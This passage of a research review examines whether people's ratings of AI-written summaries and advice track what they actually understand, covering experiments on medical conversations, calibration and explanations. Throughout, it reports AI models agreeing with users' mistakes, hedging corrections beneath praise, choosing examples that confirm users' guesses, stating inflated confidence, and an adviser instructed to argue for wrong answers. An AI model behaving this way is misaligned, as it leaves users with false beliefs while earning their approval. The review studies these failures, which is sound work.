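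QAEval, an automated check, predicted readers' quiz scores about as well as their ratings did. It generates questions from a reference text and tests whether a program can answer them from the summary. Readers scored 3.9 points higher on the quiz, on average, when a summary's QAEval score was one standard deviation higher.

### Careless readers and a possible small group

Guo and colleagues collected 1,750 readings, of which 1,346 were complete. For a stricter analysis, they kept only the 459 readings with a correct answer to an attention check and a completion time in the middle half of the range. The time limits alone exclude about half of any dataset, but roughly a third of the readings within those limits must also have failed the attention check. That is a lot for a question that was only about the text's main topic.

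Other responses also suggest carelessness. In 134 readings, the participant claimed to be an expert on the topic, even though the researchers had excluded people with medical training. These participants got about 24% of the questions right, compared with 52% for people who had never encountered the topic and 63% for those somewhat familiar with it. Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the explanation, but people clicking without reading would produce much the same result.

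Careless answers probably made both findings look weaker than they were. The link between ratings and scores was slightly weaker in the full set of 1,346 readings, at 2.6 to 4.0 points. Carelessness wouldn't by itself favour the human summaries, because readers didn't know which summaries were written by humans.

How the researchers assigned the summaries could be a bigger problem. They write that each participant evaluated "only one version". If each participant stayed with one version throughout, only about 21 people read the human summaries, and a few unusually careful readers among them could have put that group ahead of all six GPT-4 groups.

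The questions may also have favoured the human summaries. The researchers reviewed questions drafted by another language model, Llama 3, but don't specify which text it worked from. If it used the human summaries, those would contain the answers, while GPT-4's might not.

### Two earlier experiments in GPT-4's favour

*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 120 people read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions. For each case, participants saw either a summary by legal professionals from the website Justia or one that GPT-4 had written for a 12- or 13-year-old's reading level. They then identified the area of law and which way the court had ruled, such as for or against abortion rights.

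Almost everyone correctly identified the area of law. After reading GPT-4's summaries, participants answered about 80% of questions about the ruling correctly, compared with roughly 70% after reading Justia's. Participants also found GPT-4's summaries clearer, more often thought the level of detail was right, and were more willing to share them. These preferences were strongest among people without a college degree.

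The question about the ruling had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Ash and colleagues had also told GPT-4 to persuade readers to agree with the court's conclusion, which probably made the conclusion hard to miss. Readers could still know who won without understanding why.

In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) tested summaries of papers in *PNAS*, a general science journal. *PNAS* asks authors to add a short "significance statement" for people outside their field, and GPT-4 wrote alternatives from the abstracts. Each of 250 people read and rated five statements. For each one, they also answered a multiple-choice question and summarised the research in their own words.

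On seven-point scales, participants rated GPT-4's statements about one point clearer than the scientists' and felt they had understood them about one point better. Their combined comprehension scores were also higher after reading GPT-4's statements, mostly because of the written answers. They answered about 65% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after GPT-4's statements and 60% after the scientists', a difference that could be due to chance.

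The written answers are harder to interpret because GPT-4 and a related model, GPT-4o, graded them. The models weren't told which statement each person had read, but they may have given higher grades to wording that participants had borrowed from GPT-4. Markowitz had also picked the 20 pairs of statements in which GPT-4's vocabulary was simplest relative to the scientists', so a typical GPT-4 summary might help less.

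### Later tests of simplified and personalised text

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google reported a much larger test in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original passages, versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, or both. Readers of the original passages answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for readers of the simplified versions. The improvement was about the same when people couldn't look back at the text.

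Scores improved most on passages from medical research, by 14.6 points. One passage described a lung disease that leaves "unexpectedly preserved lung volumes" while "gas exchange is impaired". In Gemini's version, "the lungs cannot exchange gases properly", and correct answers to a question about the disease's effects rose by 38 points.

People also found the simplified passages easier and were more confident in their answers. Their confidence rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, but Guidroz and colleagues did not highlight better scores in those subjects. They conclude that increased confidence is a poor proxy for improved comprehension.

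Guo's group later found an advantage for a newer model. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions and then read a summary it had tailored to them. They averaged 9.83 out of 12 on the tailored summaries and 9.03 on Cochrane's, and rated the tailored ones higher on all nine scales.

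Tailoring may not explain the improvement, because the tailored summaries were shorter and always came second, after participants had discussed the research with the chatbot. The conversations sometimes misled participants. One review found that certain programmes in childcare settings made little or no difference to children's diet or exercise. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and a participant then chose answers that contradicted the review.

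Participants who gave higher ratings didn't score noticeably better on comprehension. The correlations between ratings and comprehension were all between -0.08 and 0.08. But with only 50 people, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2, so this result doesn't contradict the weak link that Guo and colleagues found.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table shows which text had the higher ratings and test scores in each experiment.

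| Experiment | Human text | Higher ratings | Higher test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Summary for the public | Neither | Human |
| Ash and colleagues | Summary by legal professionals | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Markowitz | Statement for scientists in other fields | GPT-4 | GPT-4, mainly in written answers |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Original passage | Gemini | Gemini |
| Chan and colleagues | Summary for the public | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

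In none of these experiments did people give clearly higher ratings to the text they understood less well. In four of the five, ratings favored the text people understood better, and in the other, ratings did not reflect a difference in understanding. This is more encouraging than the result of Wen and colleagues, whose participants accepted more of a model's answers after it was trained with RLHF and were right less often. But nobody had trained the models in these experiments to win approval from the people taking the test, and few of the summaries were meant to persuade anyone of something false.

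Part of the disagreement probably comes from the human-written texts. *PNAS* wants significance statements to suit "an undergraduate-educated scientist outside their field of specialty", which is a demanding level for the public. Markowitz found the statements hardly more readable than the abstracts, at 13.0 against 12.5 on a scale where higher is easier. On a similar scale, Justia's summaries scored about 30 and GPT-4's court summaries about 65. When one text is that much harder, readers can feel the difference, and they also learn more from the easier text.

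*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomised trial, also made a comparison that favoured the AI. People understood an AI-simplified scan report better than the radiologist's version, but radiologists write mainly for other doctors. The human summaries in Guo and colleagues' experiment were already written for the public, so GPT-4 had less to improve. GPT-4's versions still scored as easier on readability formulas, so simpler wording alone evidently wasn't enough to improve understanding.

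The quizzes also differed in whether they could detect omissions. Markowitz had a language model read both statements and write a question that readers could answer from either one. This is a fair test of clarity, but it can't detect a fact that one statement leaves out. Guo and colleagues asked about motivation, methods and results whichever summary people had read, so readers could lose a point if their summary left something out. A model's summary could therefore do well on the first kind of quiz and badly on the second.

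Better models may explain some of the change since Guo and colleagues' experiment, but Chan and colleagues changed too many other things to show this. A clearer test would randomly assign readers to a human summary or one by a current model, both written for the public, and use questions drawn from the original research.

### What ratings alone would have missed

Many evaluations of medical summaries still rely on ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* reviews 38 studies with 508 evaluators, and its main outcomes are ratings and readability scores. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), 13 people assessed 36 summaries. They considered 64% of GPT-4o's summaries good enough to submit, compared with 36% of the human-written ones, and rated GPT-4o's higher for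 information and readability.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o can write such summaries at least as well as people. They may be right, and their assessors included two members of a Cochrane editorial group, who could check the summaries against its guidelines. But nobody took a comprehension test, and in Guo and colleagues' experiment, ratings were similar even though what readers learned differed.

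Separate ratings for each quality can at least show more than a single overall preference. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated human summaries as more informative and faithful than those of five recent models, but rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones. If asked only for an overall preference, people could have chosen either, depending on how much they valued coherence.

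## Can a model that has the right answer still leave its readers wrong?

The summary experiments gave readers a finished text. In a conversation, people first have to tell the model enough about their problem and then recognise the useful part of its reply. If either step goes wrong, they can end up with the wrong answer, even if the model would answer correctly given all the facts.

### Ten medical scenarios

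In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios about a patient with a condition such as gallstones or pneumonia, and answered as if they were that patient. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice.

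The correct answers came from seven doctors. Three wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right choice of care. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined the four lists. A participant's choice of care had to match the doctors' exactly. The conditions a participant named counted as right if at least one was on the combined list, even if the others were wrong.

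The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' results with those of people who used the same models.

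| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model, which would put the control group's success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups didn't differ detectably in their choice of care. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

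The models could nearly always name a relevant condition, yet their users did worse at this than people with a search engine. That result is more striking than the one for choosing care, where the models themselves were much less reliable. Llama 3 chose the right care less than half the time, not significantly more often than its users did, so it often had no right answer to pass on to them.

### Where the right answer went missing

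On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only 69% of conversations with people. Fewer than 35% of people included one in their final answer. So in about 31 of every 100 conversations the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and in at least 34 more it mentioned one but the person left it out.

The first loss came partly from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

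The second loss came from choosing among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. People named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 39% of these were on the list, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. These people failed to recognise correct suggestions, while those in Balepur and colleagues' experiment often made mistakes carrying out a correct plan.

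The scoring probably exaggerates the second loss somewhat, because one match was enough and people who named fewer conditions had fewer chances to be right. But people could name as many as they liked, so someone who trusted the model completely could have copied its whole list.

Tests without human participants would have missed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient with the same three assistants, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but it did well on different scenarios than people did. The assistants' scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. In several cases, an assistant scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%.

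Afterwards, participants rated how much they had relied on different sources, how much they trusted language models, and how likely they were to recommend the models to family and friends. Bean and colleagues don't describe asking them to rate the advice itself. The experiment shows a gap between the answers the models could give and the answers participants gave, but it doesn't show whether participants approved of the conversations that left them with wrong answers.

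Approval might not have revealed much. In a small test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians gave three chatbots' answers to patients' questions clearly different ratings, while ten people without medical training rated all three about equally well. The test collected only ratings, so it did not measure what readers concluded from the answers.

### Newer models and other users

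Bean and colleagues ran their experiment between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time when the questions were formatted like an exam and 70.1% when they resembled messages from patients. No real patients took part, so the result doesn't show what people would have left out of their messages or concluded from the replies.

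Developers may be able to reduce the first loss, in what people tell the model, by having it ask follow-up questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned people to five versions of an assistant based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The versions that asked follow-up questions assessed symptoms more accurately than the one that left the conversation to the user. Such questions give the model better information, but people still have to use the model's answer.

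That second step seems harder. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people chose a level of care before and after getting advice. With Ada, a symptom-checker app, their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, it stayed at about 54%, and they recognised 8.1% of the cases that needed no doctor, down from 16.3%.

Even Ada's users switched to the right answer only 37% of the time when they had started out wrong and Ada was right. When they had started out right and Ada was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time. Berger and colleagues found similar rates, 34% and 80%, across ten datasets. People seem to give their own first answer a lot of weight whatever the source of the advice, so they reject much of the good advice as well as most of the bad.

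People with relevant training can gain a lot from using a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. Medical students presumably know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions fit, but the cases and the task also differed from Bean and colleagues', so training may not fully explain the difference in results.

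### A correction that readers miss

In the medical conversations, the right answer appeared among wrong ones. A right answer can also be hedged so heavily that readers don't take it as a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reply when a user states something false. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned it while asking for search terms or academic papers.

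Most of the models challenged false statements less often when the user wanted reading material than when the user asked for a check, so they could often identify the error but didn't always mention it. When users wanted material, 65% of replies challenged the statement to some degree, often indirectly, such as by calling it an oversimplification or controversial. In 29% of replies, and 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the model mixed a challenge with praise or confirmation, and most models tended to put the praise or confirmation first.

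The researchers then tested such replies on 300 people, 100 each whose first language was English, German or Chinese. Participants rated how accurate a false statement was on a five-point scale, read a model's reply to a student who had mentioned it, picked the three best search terms from the reply, and rated the statement again. Picking search terms hid the purpose of the experiment and gave people an ordinary reason to read. Each person saw five replies, all of one randomly assigned kind:

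- an outright statement that the user was wrong
- indirect pushback only
- praise or confirmation followed by indirect pushback
- praise or confirmation only

Among English and German speakers, only outright corrections reliably made beliefs more accurate. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an outright correction and 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback. For German speakers, the figures were 43.8% and 28.6%. Everyone within each language saw the same statements, so the difference of 15 to 18 percentage points probably comes from the replies.

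Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only praise or confirmation followed by indirect pushback changed beliefs significantly. The difference might reflect different habits of reading criticism, but it could also be chance. Each kind of reply had only about 25 readers per language and five example replies, so one unusually clear or confusing reply could have affected the result. The statements also differed between languages.

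An evaluator who checks only whether a model pushed back would count the indirect replies as successes. Yet after reading them, English and German speakers failed to call the false statement inaccurate about 71% of the time. Labelling the replies by what readers believed afterwards would have revealed this problem.

Even the outright corrections failed more than half the time. One likely reason is that replies to requests for material averaged 47 lines, and the pushback took up only two or three of them. Participants were also looking for search terms and had no reason to dwell on whether the statement was true, though a student preparing for an exam might read in much the same way. Starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" made it challenge more false statements, but the researchers tested this only on models, so readers might still miss the extra corrections.

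### Agreeing with someone who is wrong

A sycophantic model may give no correction at all. Much of the research on this goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes that study as finding that models abandoned correct answers when users challenged them and gave more favourable feedback on work that users said was their own. Preference labels could also favour a reply that agreed with the user even when it was no more truthful. These findings concern what models write and which replies people choose, but more recent experiments have measured whether users succeed.

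Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured both success and approval in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two prediction programs, each with four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. In both cases, a model that had the solutions identified what the student misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. One chatbot was instructed to agree with the student anyway, while the other had no such instruction and usually corrected the mistake.

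On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots about the same number of questions based on a misunderstanding, but they spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice from the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3% for the correcting one.

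Before and after using each chatbot, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues reversed the scale for false statements, so that a positive score always meant a correct belief, and averaged the scores. They estimate that the agreeing chatbot left this average about 22 points lower, and that the loss was much smaller among students who often used chatbots. The correcting chatbot made students' wrong beliefs less wrong, but the number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the chatbots.

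Students nonetheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, half had noticed no difference between them, and only seven described a difference related to agreement. One student who had done worse with the agreeing chatbot blamed their own questions.

Three of the eight ratings favoured the correcting chatbot, although Bo and colleagues emphasise that users didn't notice the problem. Students felt more engaged with it, thought it had helped them consider more alternatives, and believed the program had improved more. They seem to have had some sense that the work had gone better, but not to have credited the chatbot. With only 24 students, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences in the other ratings.

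The effect on performance may be smaller in everyday use, because a chatbot can only agree with a user's mistaken theory if the user reveals it. In early trials, the two chatbots gave similar answers to open questions such as what was wrong with the code, so the researchers had students write down their theories about the errors before they started.

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, approval did not reflect a large difference in results. Naveed and Fain found that users can even give lower ratings to a model that stands by correct answers. They gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions that made it more objective or more sycophantic, then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

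In discussions with 200 people, however, the objective version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. Making the model more sycophantic than the ordinary version did not raise its ratings. But the discussions were about questions with no reference answer, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, so this is evidence about approval and the model's own correctness, not reader accuracy. Participants may also have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of their final emails.

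Studies give mixed results on whether people trust a model more when it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted an agreeing model more. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that a chatbot that adapted to the user's view gained trust if its tone was neutral but lost trust if it also complimented the user. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 15 of 16 people who kept following an agreeing model said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate.

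### Examples that fit the user's guess

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false or complimenting them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. Participants guessed the rule three times and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each guess was to be correct. Before the second and third guesses, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that followed the rule.

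The researchers varied how the model chose these sequences.

| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1 had much the same effect when it had no instructions on how to choose as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. Few people found the rule, but on average people became more confident.

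Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly but assumes the examples are random. Suppose Lena thinks the rule is either "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers", and gives each a 50% chance. She mentions the first, and the assistant offers 8-10-12. If only one in ten random even sequences goes up by two, this example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so Lena raises its probability to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. But the assistant chose both examples to match her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing. A random example such as 14-2-40 would have ruled out the narrow rule.

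They also prove a more general result. If people choose guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, and the assistant draws its examples from the guess, then on average

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any possible rule, d₀ is what people saw at the start and d₁ is the assistant's example. The average belief in each rule is the same after the example as before. Individuals become more confident in whatever they guessed, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

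The strongest evidence is that more people found the rule with random sequences than with the model's own choices. More people dropped out of the random group (16%, against 2% of those who saw sequences that fitted their guess). But even if everyone who dropped out had failed, about 25% of the random group would have found the rule, roughly four times the rate with the model's own choices. The evidence that confirming a guess is worse than contradicting it is weaker. The effect on confidence was large, but the difference in how many people found the rule (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be due to chance.

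Batista and Griffiths compared people's accuracy with their confidence in their own guesses, but didn't ask them to rate the assistant, so the results don't measure approval. They also tested a version of the model told to praise people and make them feel intelligent. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate for the model with no instructions on how to choose examples. Removing flattery may therefore do little for readers' accuracy if the model still chooses examples that fit what they already believe.

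## Do explanations and a confident tone help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

People often ask a model about things they can't check themselves, so they have to judge the answer by other signs, such as how long the explanation is, how confident it sounds and whether it cites sources. These signs help only if they differ between right and wrong answers. If wrong answers come with equally good explanations, readers will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

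### Calibration error

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the answers they call 80% likely to be correct should then be correct. To measure how far people fall short of this, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence ratings and compare each group's average rating with the share that were correct:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers × |average confidence − share correct|)

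Suppose Nina rates 20 answers. She is 90% sure of ten of them, and six are right. She is 60% sure of the other ten, and five are right. Her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 30 points in the first group and 10 points in the second. The groups are the same size, so her calibration error is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.20.

Nina could have reduced the error to zero by saying 55% every time, since 11 of the 20 answers were right. But she couldn't have used those ratings to decide which answers to believe. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Nina's is 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

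### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. Its 122 participants saw 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

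| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Area under the curve** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
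| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence distinguished them fairly well, so the explanations evidently didn't convey much of that information. On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by believing the models too often.

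Some of this overconfidence could come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger set of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who roughly knew its usual accuracy would therefore have been overconfident. But the selection barely changed PaLM 2's accuracy, and people who read its answers had the largest calibration error.

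### Length and wording

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers told right answers from wrong ones and is 0.5 for chance, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest.

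Chen and colleagues' raters also gave higher scores to longer replies. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have taught models to write overly convincing explanations because raters prefer long, detailed ones, but didn't test this.

The wording of the explanations also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was highest after "I am sure" and lowest after "I am not sure". In this experiment the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so believing it didn't help. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the two matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the ratings where the explanation said "not sure" and the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" and it was above 65% but no higher than 75%, or "sure" and it was above 75%. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the table shows.

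This result was simulated, since no participant read only matched explanations. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.20 and the area under the curve was 0.65, both better than with ordinary explanations.

Matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. Participants who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%, and those who saw PaLM 2's got 45%, compared with its 47%. They mostly copied the model, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Each question had four options, so someone who correctly doubted the model's answer still had to choose among three others, usually without knowing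 which was right.

Confident wording can also lead the people who rate outputs for training to miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) secretly instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers scored the outputs for quality, and another marked whether they contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves for comparison.

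The crowd workers marked too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive outputs. They also thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary outputs, but the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but the tone may not have caused the higher scores. Better answers may also sound surer, and models told to be cautious refused to answer more often. The evidence on errors is stronger, although the researchers who checked the answers also had a hypothesis to test. Training on these workers' error marks would have penalised caution, even though cautious answers had fewer errors.

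### When the explanation is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. The claims' writers had tried to make them hard to judge, and half were false. Each person judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages, while others saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same passages.

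On average, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was quicker to use, taking one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the passages. But the results were very different depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, which it was for 78% of the claims.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
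|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help, accepting its wrong verdict 65% of the time. This doesn't show in the average because ChatGPT was usually right, and the gains on those claims outweighed the losses on the rest.

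Compared with the passages, the explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points when ChatGPT was wrong. Explanations therefore improve average accuracy only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. With explanations, though, they would still believe about two-thirds of the model's mistakes.

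ChatGPT's explanations raised people's agreement with it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Without help, people's verdicts matched ChatGPT's 61% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. Reading the explanation raised these figures by 26 and 14 points. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it.

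For people who already had the passages, however, adding the explanation raised agreement with ChatGPT by 8 points when it was right and 11 when it was wrong. The explanation seems to have made them more willing to agree without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. They took as long as people with only the passages, so they apparently read both. But each group had only 16 people, who made about 70 judgments in total on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so small differences on those claims could easily be due to chance.

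### Explanations when the evidence is one click away

A larger experiment also found that explanations added little when people had the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict and level of certainty for each claim. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

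| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Average usefulness rating (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Each group was correct 68–70% of the time, where being correct meant using a right verdict or not using a wrong one. Yet people rated explanations of the verdict significantly more useful than the bare restatement that the third group saw. People did rate advice higher when the system was right (5.3 on average) than when it was wrong (4.6), but the ratings would have misled a developer who was deciding whether to add explanations.

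People seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the reading. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% in the two groups with them. People with explanations did about as well while reading less, which may itself be a benefit.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people evaluate AI output. This is plausible, but their experiment can't show how much difference access made because every participant had it. It is also easier to hold back from a wrong verdict than to find the right one. Some participants judged the documents by their style, trusting those with statistics more even though no document named its source.

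### More accurate and more overconfident

Seeing a model's answer can make people more accurate but worse at judging how often they are right. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave online participants yes-or-no reasoning questions and asked how likely each of their answers was to be correct. Before any help, participants were right 66% of the time and expected to be right 70%. They could then revise their answers. Some first saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, some also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither.

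Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Adding the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer alone.

Both effects came from people who had been unsure of their first answer, while people who had been sure hardly changed. Among the unsure, seeing only the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0 points. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1 points.

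This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers benefit from learning how confident the model is. The results probably differ because Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, while Sun and colleagues used the confidence models stated when prompted. That stated confidence overestimated accuracy by 20% to 60% in all five models tested. When the stated confidence was 80–90%, the model's answer didn't make people more accurate, but their overconfidence still rose. The experiment measured people's confidence in their own final answers, not whether they approved of the assistant.

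### Assistants that are wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to discount an assistant's confident tone once they have seen it make mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the AI adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

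The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students and differed in whether the students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question they had been unsure of.

| Adviser's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

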